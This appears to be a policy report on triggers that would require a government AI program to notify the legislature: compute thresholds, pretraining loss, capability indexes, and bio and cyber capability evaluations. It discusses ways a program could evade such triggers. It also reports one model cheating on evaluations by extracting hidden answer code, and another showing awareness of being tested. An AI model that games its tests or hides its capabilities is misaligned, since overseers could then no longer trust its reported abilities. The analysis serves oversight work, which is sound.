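A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a level of capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two.

At that rate the requirement halves every four to five months and would fall 36-fold between two of the FRONTIER Act's biennial reviews. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much.

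The sixfold figure is an average, and dividing by it every year assumes that the gains apply equally to training runs of every size. They may not, because many improvements help large runs more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* His hypothetical example is a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A method that saves a lot at 10²⁶ may therefore save less at 10²⁴, and the real requirement would then fall more slowly than the formula suggests.

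A government program may also lack the best methods, because companies keep them secret. But it could get them very quickly by hiring a leading company or taking over its work, and the drafter of a notice statute can't know which kind of program the statute will cover. It would be safer to assume that the government has the best methods.

#### Other people's training

A program can also benefit from training that doesn't appear in its own total. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose the stronger model is the one with 1 trillion active parameters, which took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. It generates 1 trillion tokens of worked examples, which takes about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. The program then trains a model a tenth as large on 10 trillion tokens, including those examples, which takes another 6 × 10²⁴. The new model's total is 8 × 10²⁴,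 below even the EU's threshold, although much of its ability may come from a model whose training exceeded every threshold.

The AI Act's preamble counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data. This would add the 2 × 10²⁴ operations used to generate the data, but not the 1.2 × 10²⁶ used to train the stronger model that produced it. A notice statute could count both, but then nearly every small model that learned from a large one would exceed the threshold, including many that legislators don't need to know about.

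A similar problem arises when an agency builds on an existing model. If an agency obtained the weights of a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and used another 10²⁴ to train it further, counting only the agency's own training would put the project far below a 10²⁶ threshold. Including the original training would put the model above the threshold from the start. It would stay there after every later round of training, so the threshold could not distinguish a minor adjustment from a major advance. The agency may not even know how much compute the original training used, since companies usually keep that figure confidential.

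A better rule for this case would require the program to notify the legislature when it acquired the weights of a model above the threshold, and again whenever its own further training passed a set amount of compute. The second requirement resembles Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal for reports on each scale-up. The government could calculate the compute used in further training from its own logs, regardless of what the company had disclosed.

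#### Computation after training

A model can also become more useful without more training if its operator lets it use more computation on each problem. It might reason for longer, make many attempts and choose the best, or work as a team of copies. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that makes repeated attempts. None of the EU, US and UK legal thresholds the paper reviews counts inference compute, the computation a model uses while working.

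Until recently, developers had some reason to expect the gains from more computation per task to level off. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes models that improve only up to the amount of computation per task they used in training from models that keep improving well beyond it. Some current models are of the second kind, and he expects AI companies to get better at building them. A government with a very large cluster could give such a model far more computation than any ordinary customer would buy, without changing the model's training compute.

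Metering the computation a model uses after training would not be a simple fix. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to govern this computation and judged none adequate against a highly capable state that operates the model itself. He was thinking of states that evade outside rules. An executive that had to notify its own legislature would have similar technical means of evasion, although its staff could report the evasion and its budget would need the legislature's approval.

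### Lower thresholds and wider counts

The obvious response to efficiency gains is to lower the threshold. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) recommends covering models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, with a review by a government agency at least once a year. It would apply the rules only to developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would suit a state laboratory, which may earn nothing. Anthropic also foresees adding a capability threshold as the compute needed for dangerous models falls.

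At sixfold a year, lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations makes up for about 15 months of progress. After that, the same problem returns unless the threshold keeps falling. A statute could set a formula, such as dividing the threshold by six every year, or let an expert body revise it. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest tying revisions to broad capability tests. When a new model matched the previous best with fewer operations, the regulator would lower the threshold accordingly. This would follow actual progress more closely than a formula would. For a secret program, however, someone would need to compare classified results with public ones, and an executive that controlled the revisions could delay them.

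A falling threshold also produces more notices. In a year of continuous training, the example cluster could complete about three runs of 10²⁶ operations, 31 of 10²⁵, or more than 100 of 2.8 × 10²⁴. Many of the smaller runs would be experiments or routine updates. A committee could ask for one notice per family of models and a quarterly list of the rest, but below some level the threshold would no longer separate important models from routine work.

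Cumulative counting adds up the compute from every training stage, including runs split between laboratories and work done by contractors, so a program can't stay under the threshold by calling the last part of training an update. But it doesn't catch a capable model trained with little compute, as Anthropic's disclosure shows.

Another option is to base the trigger on the size of the computing cluster. Executive Order 14110's cluster threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second corresponds to about 100,000 H100 chips at peak speed. At 40% of peak, such a cluster could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. Building the cluster takes much longer and produces contracts, power connections and budget requests, so the executive would find it hard to conceal from a legislature that looked. The trigger would warn legislators early about what a program could attempt, but after the first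 notice they would learn nothing more until the program built another cluster. A program could also avoid the trigger by spreading its work over several smaller sites.

A trigger based on the program's total compute would cover more than a threshold for single models, including pretraining, failed runs, small experiments, synthetic data and the AI agents that help with research. The best available evidence that this total can grow while individual models remain modest comes from Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If all of that quarter's spending had gone to training, at $2 per H100 hour and 40% of peak performance, it would have paid for about 70 runs of 10²⁶ operations. Much of the money goes to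 serving customers, but the comparison suggests how little of a developer's activity a single-model threshold may cover.

Legislators could, for instance, require notice whenever a program's total computing use for a quarter doubled. This would catch any rapid expansion in computing, including heavy use of a finished model. It would miss gains from better algorithms run on the same machines. Unless someone sorted the work by purpose, increases unrelated to AI capability would also trigger notice, such as when a laboratory ran more climate simulations.

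### Accounting for a program's compute

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how such sorting could work. They want AI companies to slow down by moving compute away from research that makes models more capable, which requires a way to check where the compute goes. A company would log every job on its chips, recording each job's owner, chip type, period and, for research jobs, code and data. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, and AI and human reviewers would decide which jobs served to improve capabilities. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them.

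In one example, a company uses 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers, while 7% sits idle because some chips are always spare or broken. Safety filters and other research account for most of the rest. A state program with no customers would have a very different breakdown. A legislature might learn most from a sudden shift in how compute is used, such as a laboratory moving half its machines from physics to AI.

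Dean and Larsen do not consider their basic method robust enough against a company that wants to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even under strong pressure to evade, but nobody has yet shown that a real audit can achieve that figure. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) add that they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

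Even a 6% error could hide a large training run. The 25,000-chip cluster performs about 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. If the error is a share of all compute, 6% of that is 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly twice the EU's threshold for a single model. An audit this accurate would reliably show whether a program had doubled in size, but it could miss one efficient training run. Auditors of a state program would therefore need to inspect the largest individual jobs as well as total compute.

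Dean and Larsen classify the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning as internal use of models, along with coding agents and evaluations. This grouping is reasonable for describing how a company uses its chips, but a statute that borrowed it and counted only jobs labeled as research would omit a large part of reinforcement learning. The model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations in that stage might then fall back under 10²⁶.

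Compute accounting would have uses beyond a compute trigger. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly any limit on AI research needs it, because a developer could otherwise do the forbidden work on machines nobody monitors. Legislative notice needs it for the same reason, since a certifier who tests every model on the declared cluster will learn nothing about a model on an undeclared one. Anthropic has begun to publish figures of this kind voluntarily, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes compute allocation among three measures that the company wants outside evaluators to monitor.

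Two of the evasions that most worry Dean and Larsen are using outside compute and labeling capabilities research as something else. A government could easily do either. It can ask a contractor to train a model on the contractor's own machines, or it can classify a project under a name that reveals nothing. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state expressly that they do neither, in documents that carry penalties for false statements, first in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires and later in financial disclosures. A government laboratory files neither document, so a notice statute would have to create an equivalent, such as a quarterly statement to the committees, signed by the program's director, that lists every cluster and contractor the program used.

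## Pretraining loss and capability indexes as triggers

Pretraining loss and capability indexes measure the model itself, while a program's computing records show only what went into it. Loss and index scores can therefore detect a strong model that took little compute to train. A laboratory can check loss during pretraining, but it can't calculate an index score until the model is ready for testing, usually after reinforcement learning.

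### Loss and perplexity

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes the calculation. The evaluator looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages over all *n* tokens:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

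Suppose the test text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.77. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.2, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Either number can be calculated from the other, and OpenAI reports its loss figures as "log-perplexity".

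Small differences in loss can accompany large differences in ability. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 on OpenAI's test data, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The typical probability given to the correct token rose only from 40% to 47% between the two models.

### Capability indexes

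A capability index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The usual method is item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who had answered different exam questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, the source of the sixfold efficiency estimate, apply the idea to AI. They assume that each model has a capability *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty *d* and a slope *s*, which describes how sharply scores rise as models become capable enough to do well on it. An S-shaped curve connects them, and a standard formula for such a curve is:

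expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s* × (*C* − *d*)))

With a slope of 0.1, a model of capability 150 should score 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 140 and 27% on one of difficulty 160. Ho and colleagues started with the scores of about 200 models on 40 benchmarks and worked backward to the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best. Results on only some of the benchmarks are enough to place a model on the scale.

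Epoch AI maintains a public capability index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The online guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, using the company's internal benchmarks as well as outside ones.

### The proposal to limit loss

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed using loss to help slow AI development. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that a modern model's abilities come mostly from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data. Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's practice of monitoring the reasoning a model writes out as it works. *OpenAI proposes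 "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage in full.

Pachocki's reasons for choosing loss would also appeal to someone drafting a notice statute. Loss summarizes broad ability in one number, saturates less easily than ordinary benchmarks, and may signal abilities that nobody has thought to test, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) recounts. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier stage.

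He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. OpenAI's best internal model had reached 0.732 by November. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Getting from 0.732 to 0.70 would take about two and a half months at the recent rate, but nearly a year and a half at the older one.

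*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses of pretraining loss as a measure that Pachocki himself named. Loss figures from different laboratories are hard to compare. Loss is not tied to tests that could guide decisions about a model. It leaves out advances made after pretraining. Some of any text is unpredictable, so loss also has a floor, but nobody knows how low it is.

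### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered for Anthropic on December 4. He published the company's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be. But he thinks loss has three drawbacks as a limit.

The most damaging is that loss misses gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan illustrated this with OpenAI's published losses and Anthropic's index scores for the same models, which Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and 机器之心 both report:

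| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss trigger set at 0.88 would have produced a notice about GPT-4.5 but none about o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. Very low loss is therefore good evidence that a model is strong, but a model with higher loss may be strong too. A notice statute that used a loss trigger would produce few false alarms but could miss many strong models.

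Kaplan also objects that developers can make loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. They normally make smaller adjustments to a model's weights toward the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. Changing that schedule, or training partly on an objective other than predicting the next token, can leave the measured loss higher without weakening the model that comes out of reinforcement learning. Customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss, so a worse figure doesn't hurt sales. To lower an index score, a company would have to make a worse product or misreport the results, and auditors could catch misreporting more easily.

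His remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push laboratories toward smaller pretrained models and more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. Anthropic compared four Claude models that went through reinforcement learning together. Their scores for misaligned behavior, where lower is better, ranged from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, and his caution is justified because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested.

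Larsen and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project two days before Kaplan, think a loss limit is worth having but worse than other ways of slowing down. They worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. Thieves could steal these unused discoveries, or a company that abandoned the limit could catch up very quickly. They also think reinforcement learning alone may be enough to turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

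### When crossing the line only requires notice

Several of these objections are weaker when a program may cross the threshold freely and only has to report that it did. Unused methods don't accumulate, because the program can use each one as soon as it works. There is also less incentive to switch to reinforcement learning, since few laboratories would redesign their training to avoid sending a notice, though one whose leaders feared hearings might. It also matters less that the threshold isn't linked to particular dangers, because legislators who receive a notice can ask for tests of what the model can do.

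Manipulation remains a risk because even a weak motive is enough when evasion takes almost no effort. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that could never output the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to catch such a crude change. Subtler changes to the training objective or the data would be harder to call cheating, and auditors would have to read the training code and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden ability.

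A loss trigger still misses gains from reinforcement learning because loss itself doesn't capture them. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A legislature relying on loss would have learned very little about the arrival of reasoning models. Letting a model reason for longer doesn't reduce its loss either, so a loss trigger also misses gains from extra computation after training.

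Anthropic's 2026 figures, as reported by 机器之心, show the same problem in current models. The AECI score rose by 4.7 points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and by 4.8 points from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, but the loss fell by 0.002 in the first case and 0.011 in the second. A trigger based on falls in loss would have treated these two similar advances very differently.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much capability improvement pretraining loss fails to capture. Among 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ECI scores at equal loss rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved overall. That share could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 75%, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the closed models of leading companies. If it does, a program could keep its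 loss just above the trigger threshold and still improve at about half the overall rate without having to notify the legislature.

The gap would be wider for some government programs. An agency that acquired a company's pretrained model and did only reinforcement learning on it might never cross a loss threshold again, however much the model improved. If the company provided only the finished model, the agency might not have the pretrained version needed to measure loss.

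### A test set that someone else holds

Anthropic and OpenAI publish loss figures on different scales because each company measures on its own data and in its own units. Anthropic's figures range from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.225 for its best internal model, while OpenAI's range from about 0.99 to 0.73. Kaplan therefore compares only the shapes of the two curves. OpenAI's test data comes from its own codebase, and the company says the set is small.

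Part of the difference comes from how developers cut text into tokens. In the three-token example, the negative logarithms added up to 2.3. A developer that cut the same text into four tokens, with the same total, would report a loss of 0.58 instead of 0.77, although its model predicted the text equally well. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. Dividing the total by the number of characters removes this distortion, so a statute should specify loss per character or a similar unit. Otherwise a program could raise its reported loss by switching to longer tokens.

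A statute would also need a fixed test set held by someone outside the program. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could assemble one fairly easily. Ivanov's results support this, because his models' losses on web text, computer code and miscellaneous data correlated strongly. Losses on individual data sets correlated less strongly, so the holder should use several. Heavy training on a subject such as virology might still barely change a model's loss on general text, so legislators who cared about that subject would want a separate test set for it.

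Test sets are usually kept secret so that developers can't train on them and get flattering results. If staff at a program hoping to avoid notice knew what the set contained, they could instead remove similar material from the training data to keep the test loss high. The holder would therefore have to run the test inside the laboratory, or watch staff run it, without leaving the text behind. It would also have to replace the text from time to time, since later models will have been trained on material that quotes or discusses it. Each time, it would have to retest some older models on the new set to keep the threshold comparable.

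### Who controls the index

A capability index measures gains that pretraining loss does not. With a threshold of 140 on Anthropic's index, o1 and o3 would have required notice, but GPT-4.5 would not. Kaplan argues that an index is expensive to manipulate, but this argument relies on a company's need to sell good products. A state laboratory has no customers to lose. It could get a low score by testing a strong model with poor tools or little time to reason, and its staff might then use the same model at full strength.

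Test conditions can affect scores even without bad faith. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's models in their public ones, so the two companies' AECI scores are not strictly comparable. A statute could require the program to test a model with at least the tools and computation that the program's staff use.

The choice of benchmarks determines which abilities an index measures. An index made mostly of mathematics and programming problems would be a poor measure of a model built to plan military operations. The method tolerates missing scores, which reduces the testing required but would also let a program leave out the tests on which its model did best. The omission would hardly matter if ability were a single quantity, as the method assumes, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is too simple. An outside body should therefore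 choose a minimum set of benchmarks that the program must run in full.

Benchmarks also become less useful for comparing models as the models improve. On a benchmark of difficulty 100, with the same slope of 0.1 as before, a model of capability 150 should score 99.3% and one of capability 160 should score 99.8%. A few mislabeled questions could hide that difference. On a benchmark of difficulty 155, the same two models should score 38% and 62%. An index can distinguish between strong models only if someone keeps adding harder tests, and an executive could make it useless by not funding them.

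Adding tests to the index creates a legal difficulty because the method fits all the scores together, so new results can shift the scores of older models. A threshold of 190 might then represent a different level of capability than it did when Congress enacted it. The statute could instead tie the threshold to a named public model, for example by requiring notice when a program's model scored 10 points above the public model on the same version of the index.

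Even a well-maintained index is imprecise. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a plausible range from 151.5 to 158.4. The best models' scores have been rising by about 16.6 points a year, so that range covers roughly five months of progress. Since an unnecessary notice does little harm, a statute could require one when the top of a model's range passed the threshold. If the threshold were 156, a government model with Gemini 3 Pro's results would require notice, even though its best estimate was two points lower.

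## Results of dangerous-capability tests as a trigger

Dangerous-capability evaluations directly test for abilities such as helping someone make a weapon or break into a power grid's controls, whereas an index score shows only how strong a model is overall. AI companies already use the results to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, and a statute could make them the trigger for telling Congress about a government model. However, these tests take much longer than reading a computing log, and their results are often open to argument.

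### A trial with novices

One kind of evaluation measures how much a model helps people with little training at tasks related to weapons. The largest published trial in a physical laboratory ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to have access to the leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to have only the internet. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. They received no protocol and had to choose their own materials. The models' safety filters were off, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

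The main outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the group without AI (6.6%) completed all three. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a person 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

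So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The trial was also slow. Four frontier models came out while it was running, and the project took a team of four more than a year, according to a METR (2026) post on the trial's lessons.

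Tests on a computer are quicker and can give the opposite result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Both studies used models of roughly the same generation, so the difference in results probably comes mostly from the tasks. Written answers don't require steady hands or the ability to tell whether cells look healthy. Under a statute requiring notice when a model tripled novices' success, the computer study would have triggered a notice but the laboratory trial would not.

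Companies run trials with novices because anyone might use a released model. A government laboratory's users are its own scientists, and novices would get the model only if someone leaked, stole or released it. Legislators would therefore learn more from a trial with experts. METR expects such trials to be substantially harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at novel research is difficult to define.

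### A cyber exercise

Tests of hacking ability usually give a clearer answer. In the simplest exercise, capture the flag, the tester builds an isolated computer system with a known weakness and hides a short string of text, the flag, where an ordinary user can't read it. The model gets a command line, some hacking tools and a time limit. It has to find the weakness, write code that exploits it and read the flag. Software then checks the string, which leaves little room for dispute. The tester repeats this on many systems of varying difficulty and reports the share the model solved.

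Longer exercises connect several machines into a network. The model has to get into one machine, steal passwords there, move on to the next and reach a target. The tester counts how many of these steps the model completes.

Capture-the-flag exercises cover only limited aspects of real cyber threats, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* acknowledges. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) reports that AI agents inside four leading companies could find software vulnerabilities and complete other easily checked projects that would take experts days or weeks, but were significantly weaker at stealth, strategic judgment and anticipating an adversary. An exercise with nobody defending the network doesn't measure those skills. A model could therefore pass a threshold based on captured flags well before it could attack a defended power grid, which is an acceptable error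 when the threshold triggers a notice to the legislature.

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model sometimes cheated by exploiting the test environment, in one case extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In most tests, cheating is a good reason to mark the attempt as a failure. But in a cyber exercise, breaking into the scoring system demonstrates the ability being tested, so a statute should count it as a success.

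The drafter must also choose what to compare a score with. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model scored far above Claude Opus 4.8 on skills such as writing exploits, but only modestly above an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. If a government program had built the same three models, a trigger based on large gains over its previous best would probably not have required notice of Mythos 5. A trigger set at a fixed score would avoid this problem because it would not depend on the scores of earlier models.

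### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR uses the results to assess the risks of models that act on their own, but the time horizon does not measure any particular danger.

METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. It then connects the model to software tools and adjusts the setup on a small set of practice tasks. The model makes six attempts at each task in a larger set, about 1,000 attempts in all, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

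chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

A model's 50% time horizon, *h*, is the length of task, measured by the time a person needs, that it completes half the time. A technical note by METR (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate *p* as *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*), where *β* describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If *h* is 16 hours and *β* is 1, the horizon at an 80% success rate is only 4 hours. A statute that referred to "a 10-hour time horizon" without giving a success rate could therefore cover this model or not, depending on whether the reader assumed 50% or 80%.

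METR also calculates a 95% interval by repeatedly drawing random samples of its tasks and attempts and refitting the curve to each. The interval can be very wide. In early 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The central estimate and upper bound would meet a 10-hour trigger, but the lower bound would not, so the statute must state which one counts.

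The table applies a 10-hour trigger to four estimates. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from a January post by METR (2026) on the limits of the method. GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice because its result depends on how the tester treats cheating.

| Model | Estimate in hours (95% interval) | Fires on lower bound? | Fires on central estimate? | Fires on upper bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 (1.8 to 20.4) | No | No | Yes |
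| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 (8.5 to 55) | No | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating marked as failure | 11.3 (5 to 40) | No | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating left out | 71 (13 to 11,400) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the interval is read as a rough probability, a lower-bound trigger requires notice only once the certifier is about 97.5% sure that the horizon exceeds 10 hours. A trigger on the central estimate requires notice at about 50%, and one on the upper bound at about 2.5%. In the earlier example of misses and false alarms, notice became worthwhile at about 5%, which is much closer to the upper-bound trigger than to the other two.

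An upper-bound rule would have triggered a notice about Claude Opus 4.5, although the best estimate for that model was less than half the threshold. But the rule also gives the program a reason to test well, because a careless test with few tasks generally produces a wider interval, so the upper bound crosses the threshold sooner. Under a lower-bound rule, such a test would delay the notice.

### Three ways to word the trigger

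A statute could require notice when a model reaches a set score on a named test, when the certifier finds that the model has a described capability, or when the certifier cannot rule that capability out. The same evidence can trigger notice under one wording but not another.

A trigger that names a test score is the easiest to apply, as long as the test works. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon jumped beyond 270 hours when METR counted cheating as success, and METR did not consider any of its figures for the model robust. It still judged, from other benchmarks and the long-term trend, that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones and could not fully automate AI research.

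#### Findings

A finding can draw on all the evidence, but someone has to interpret its wording. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for models that can "significantly help" capable groups create chemical or biological weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. In its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged that, on a very literal reading of the threshold, this model and many others already gave significant help because they made such groups more productive in general. Anthropic interpreted the threshold as requiring a major step change, concluded that the model had not crossed it, and expected to revise the wording.

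That interpretation is sensible, and a company may revise its own policy. But an executive branch that did the same with a statute would be narrowing its duty to notify the legislature after seeing the test results.

The remedy is to settle the definitions before testing. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) shows how Amazon did this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company specified how much education a novice could have (for chemistry, at least one college course but no completed degree) and limited the scenarios to attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. One group planned an attack without the model, another used it from the start, and a third planned without it and then revised the plan with its help. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which group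 had written each one.

The model sometimes gave instructions as good as an expert's for all four kinds of weapon, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons. A statute triggered by expert-level instructions might therefore have required notice about all four kinds, while a statute triggered by material improvement might have required notice only about radiological weapons.

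The comparison should also specify the date of the tools used as its baseline. Gupta and colleagues compared the model with public tools, specifically internet search, whereas Anthropic compares its models with what people could do using the tools of 2023. If the baseline is whatever the public can use now, it will rise as free AI models improve. A government model could then become much more dangerous without its measured advantage growing. A fixed baseline such as Anthropic's would avoid this.

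#### Inability to rule a capability out

Companies have increasingly applied safeguards before confirming that a model has a dangerous capability. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out the weapons-related capability they were meant to address, although it had not determined that the model had it. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's trials with novices contributed to the decision. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

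The doubt has since moved to higher levels of capability. Anthropic found it "hard to be confident" whether Claude Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, and applied filters and access controls anyway. By June 2026, it was treating Mythos 5 as having that capability. It judged Mythos 5 to be below the threshold for novel weapons, but much less clearly than earlier models. In 2025, a statute that required a positive finding might have produced no notices, while one triggered by doubt would have produced two.

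The "cannot rule out" wording still needs a figure. Suppose the certifier has only the laboratory trial, where the plausible effect of AI ran from 0.74 to 2.6 times. That evidence doesn't show that the models doubled novices' success, but it doesn't rule out a doubling either, so a "cannot rule out" trigger set at twofold would fire. One set at fivefold would not, because the trial does rule out an effect that large. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters expected a human-caused outbreak to be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold effect. A legislature would probably want to be told before that point, which favors a figure nearer two.

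A program might also claim to have ruled out a dangerous capability on very little evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from either Beam or another model, Kimi K3. The result was not statistically significant and one outlier affected it, yet the report concludes that neither model offers novices material help. Such a trial leaves that question open, and comparing two models can't show how much either adds to an internet search. A statute should therefore define "ruling out", for instance by requiring the upper end of a 95% interval to fall below the stated figure.

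This wording may also keep triggering notices indefinitely. Once the certifier can't rule out a capability in one model, it usually won't be able to rule it out in stronger models either, so legislators will learn nothing new from later notices. Separate thresholds would help. The program could send one notice when it can't rule out help with known weapons, another when it can't rule out help with novel weapons, and none in between unless the evidence changed substantially.

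### When tests saturate

A test saturates when models do so well on it that it can no longer distinguish between them. METR estimates a model's horizon by finding the task length at which the model goes from succeeding to failing. If the model completes nearly every task, there are few failures to base the estimate on, and the results of a handful of tasks can change it greatly. When METR excluded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts, it had no data for several informative long tasks, and the upper bound on the model's horizon rose to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

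A test can stop giving reliable results for the newest models faster than Congress amends a law. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, put leading models such as OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. A drafter in the spring of 2025 might have chosen 40 hours, more than 20 times as long, as a safely distant trigger. By May 2026, the confidence interval for Claude Mythos Preview included 40 hours. METR's measurements were reliable only up to 16 hours, so nobody could have determined from that test whether the model had reached the trigger.

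The problem also occurs outside METR's tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a different set to measure what models can do without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly saturated that set, and its estimated time horizon ranged from 8 minutes to an hour. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models could exceed 7 minutes by 2028.

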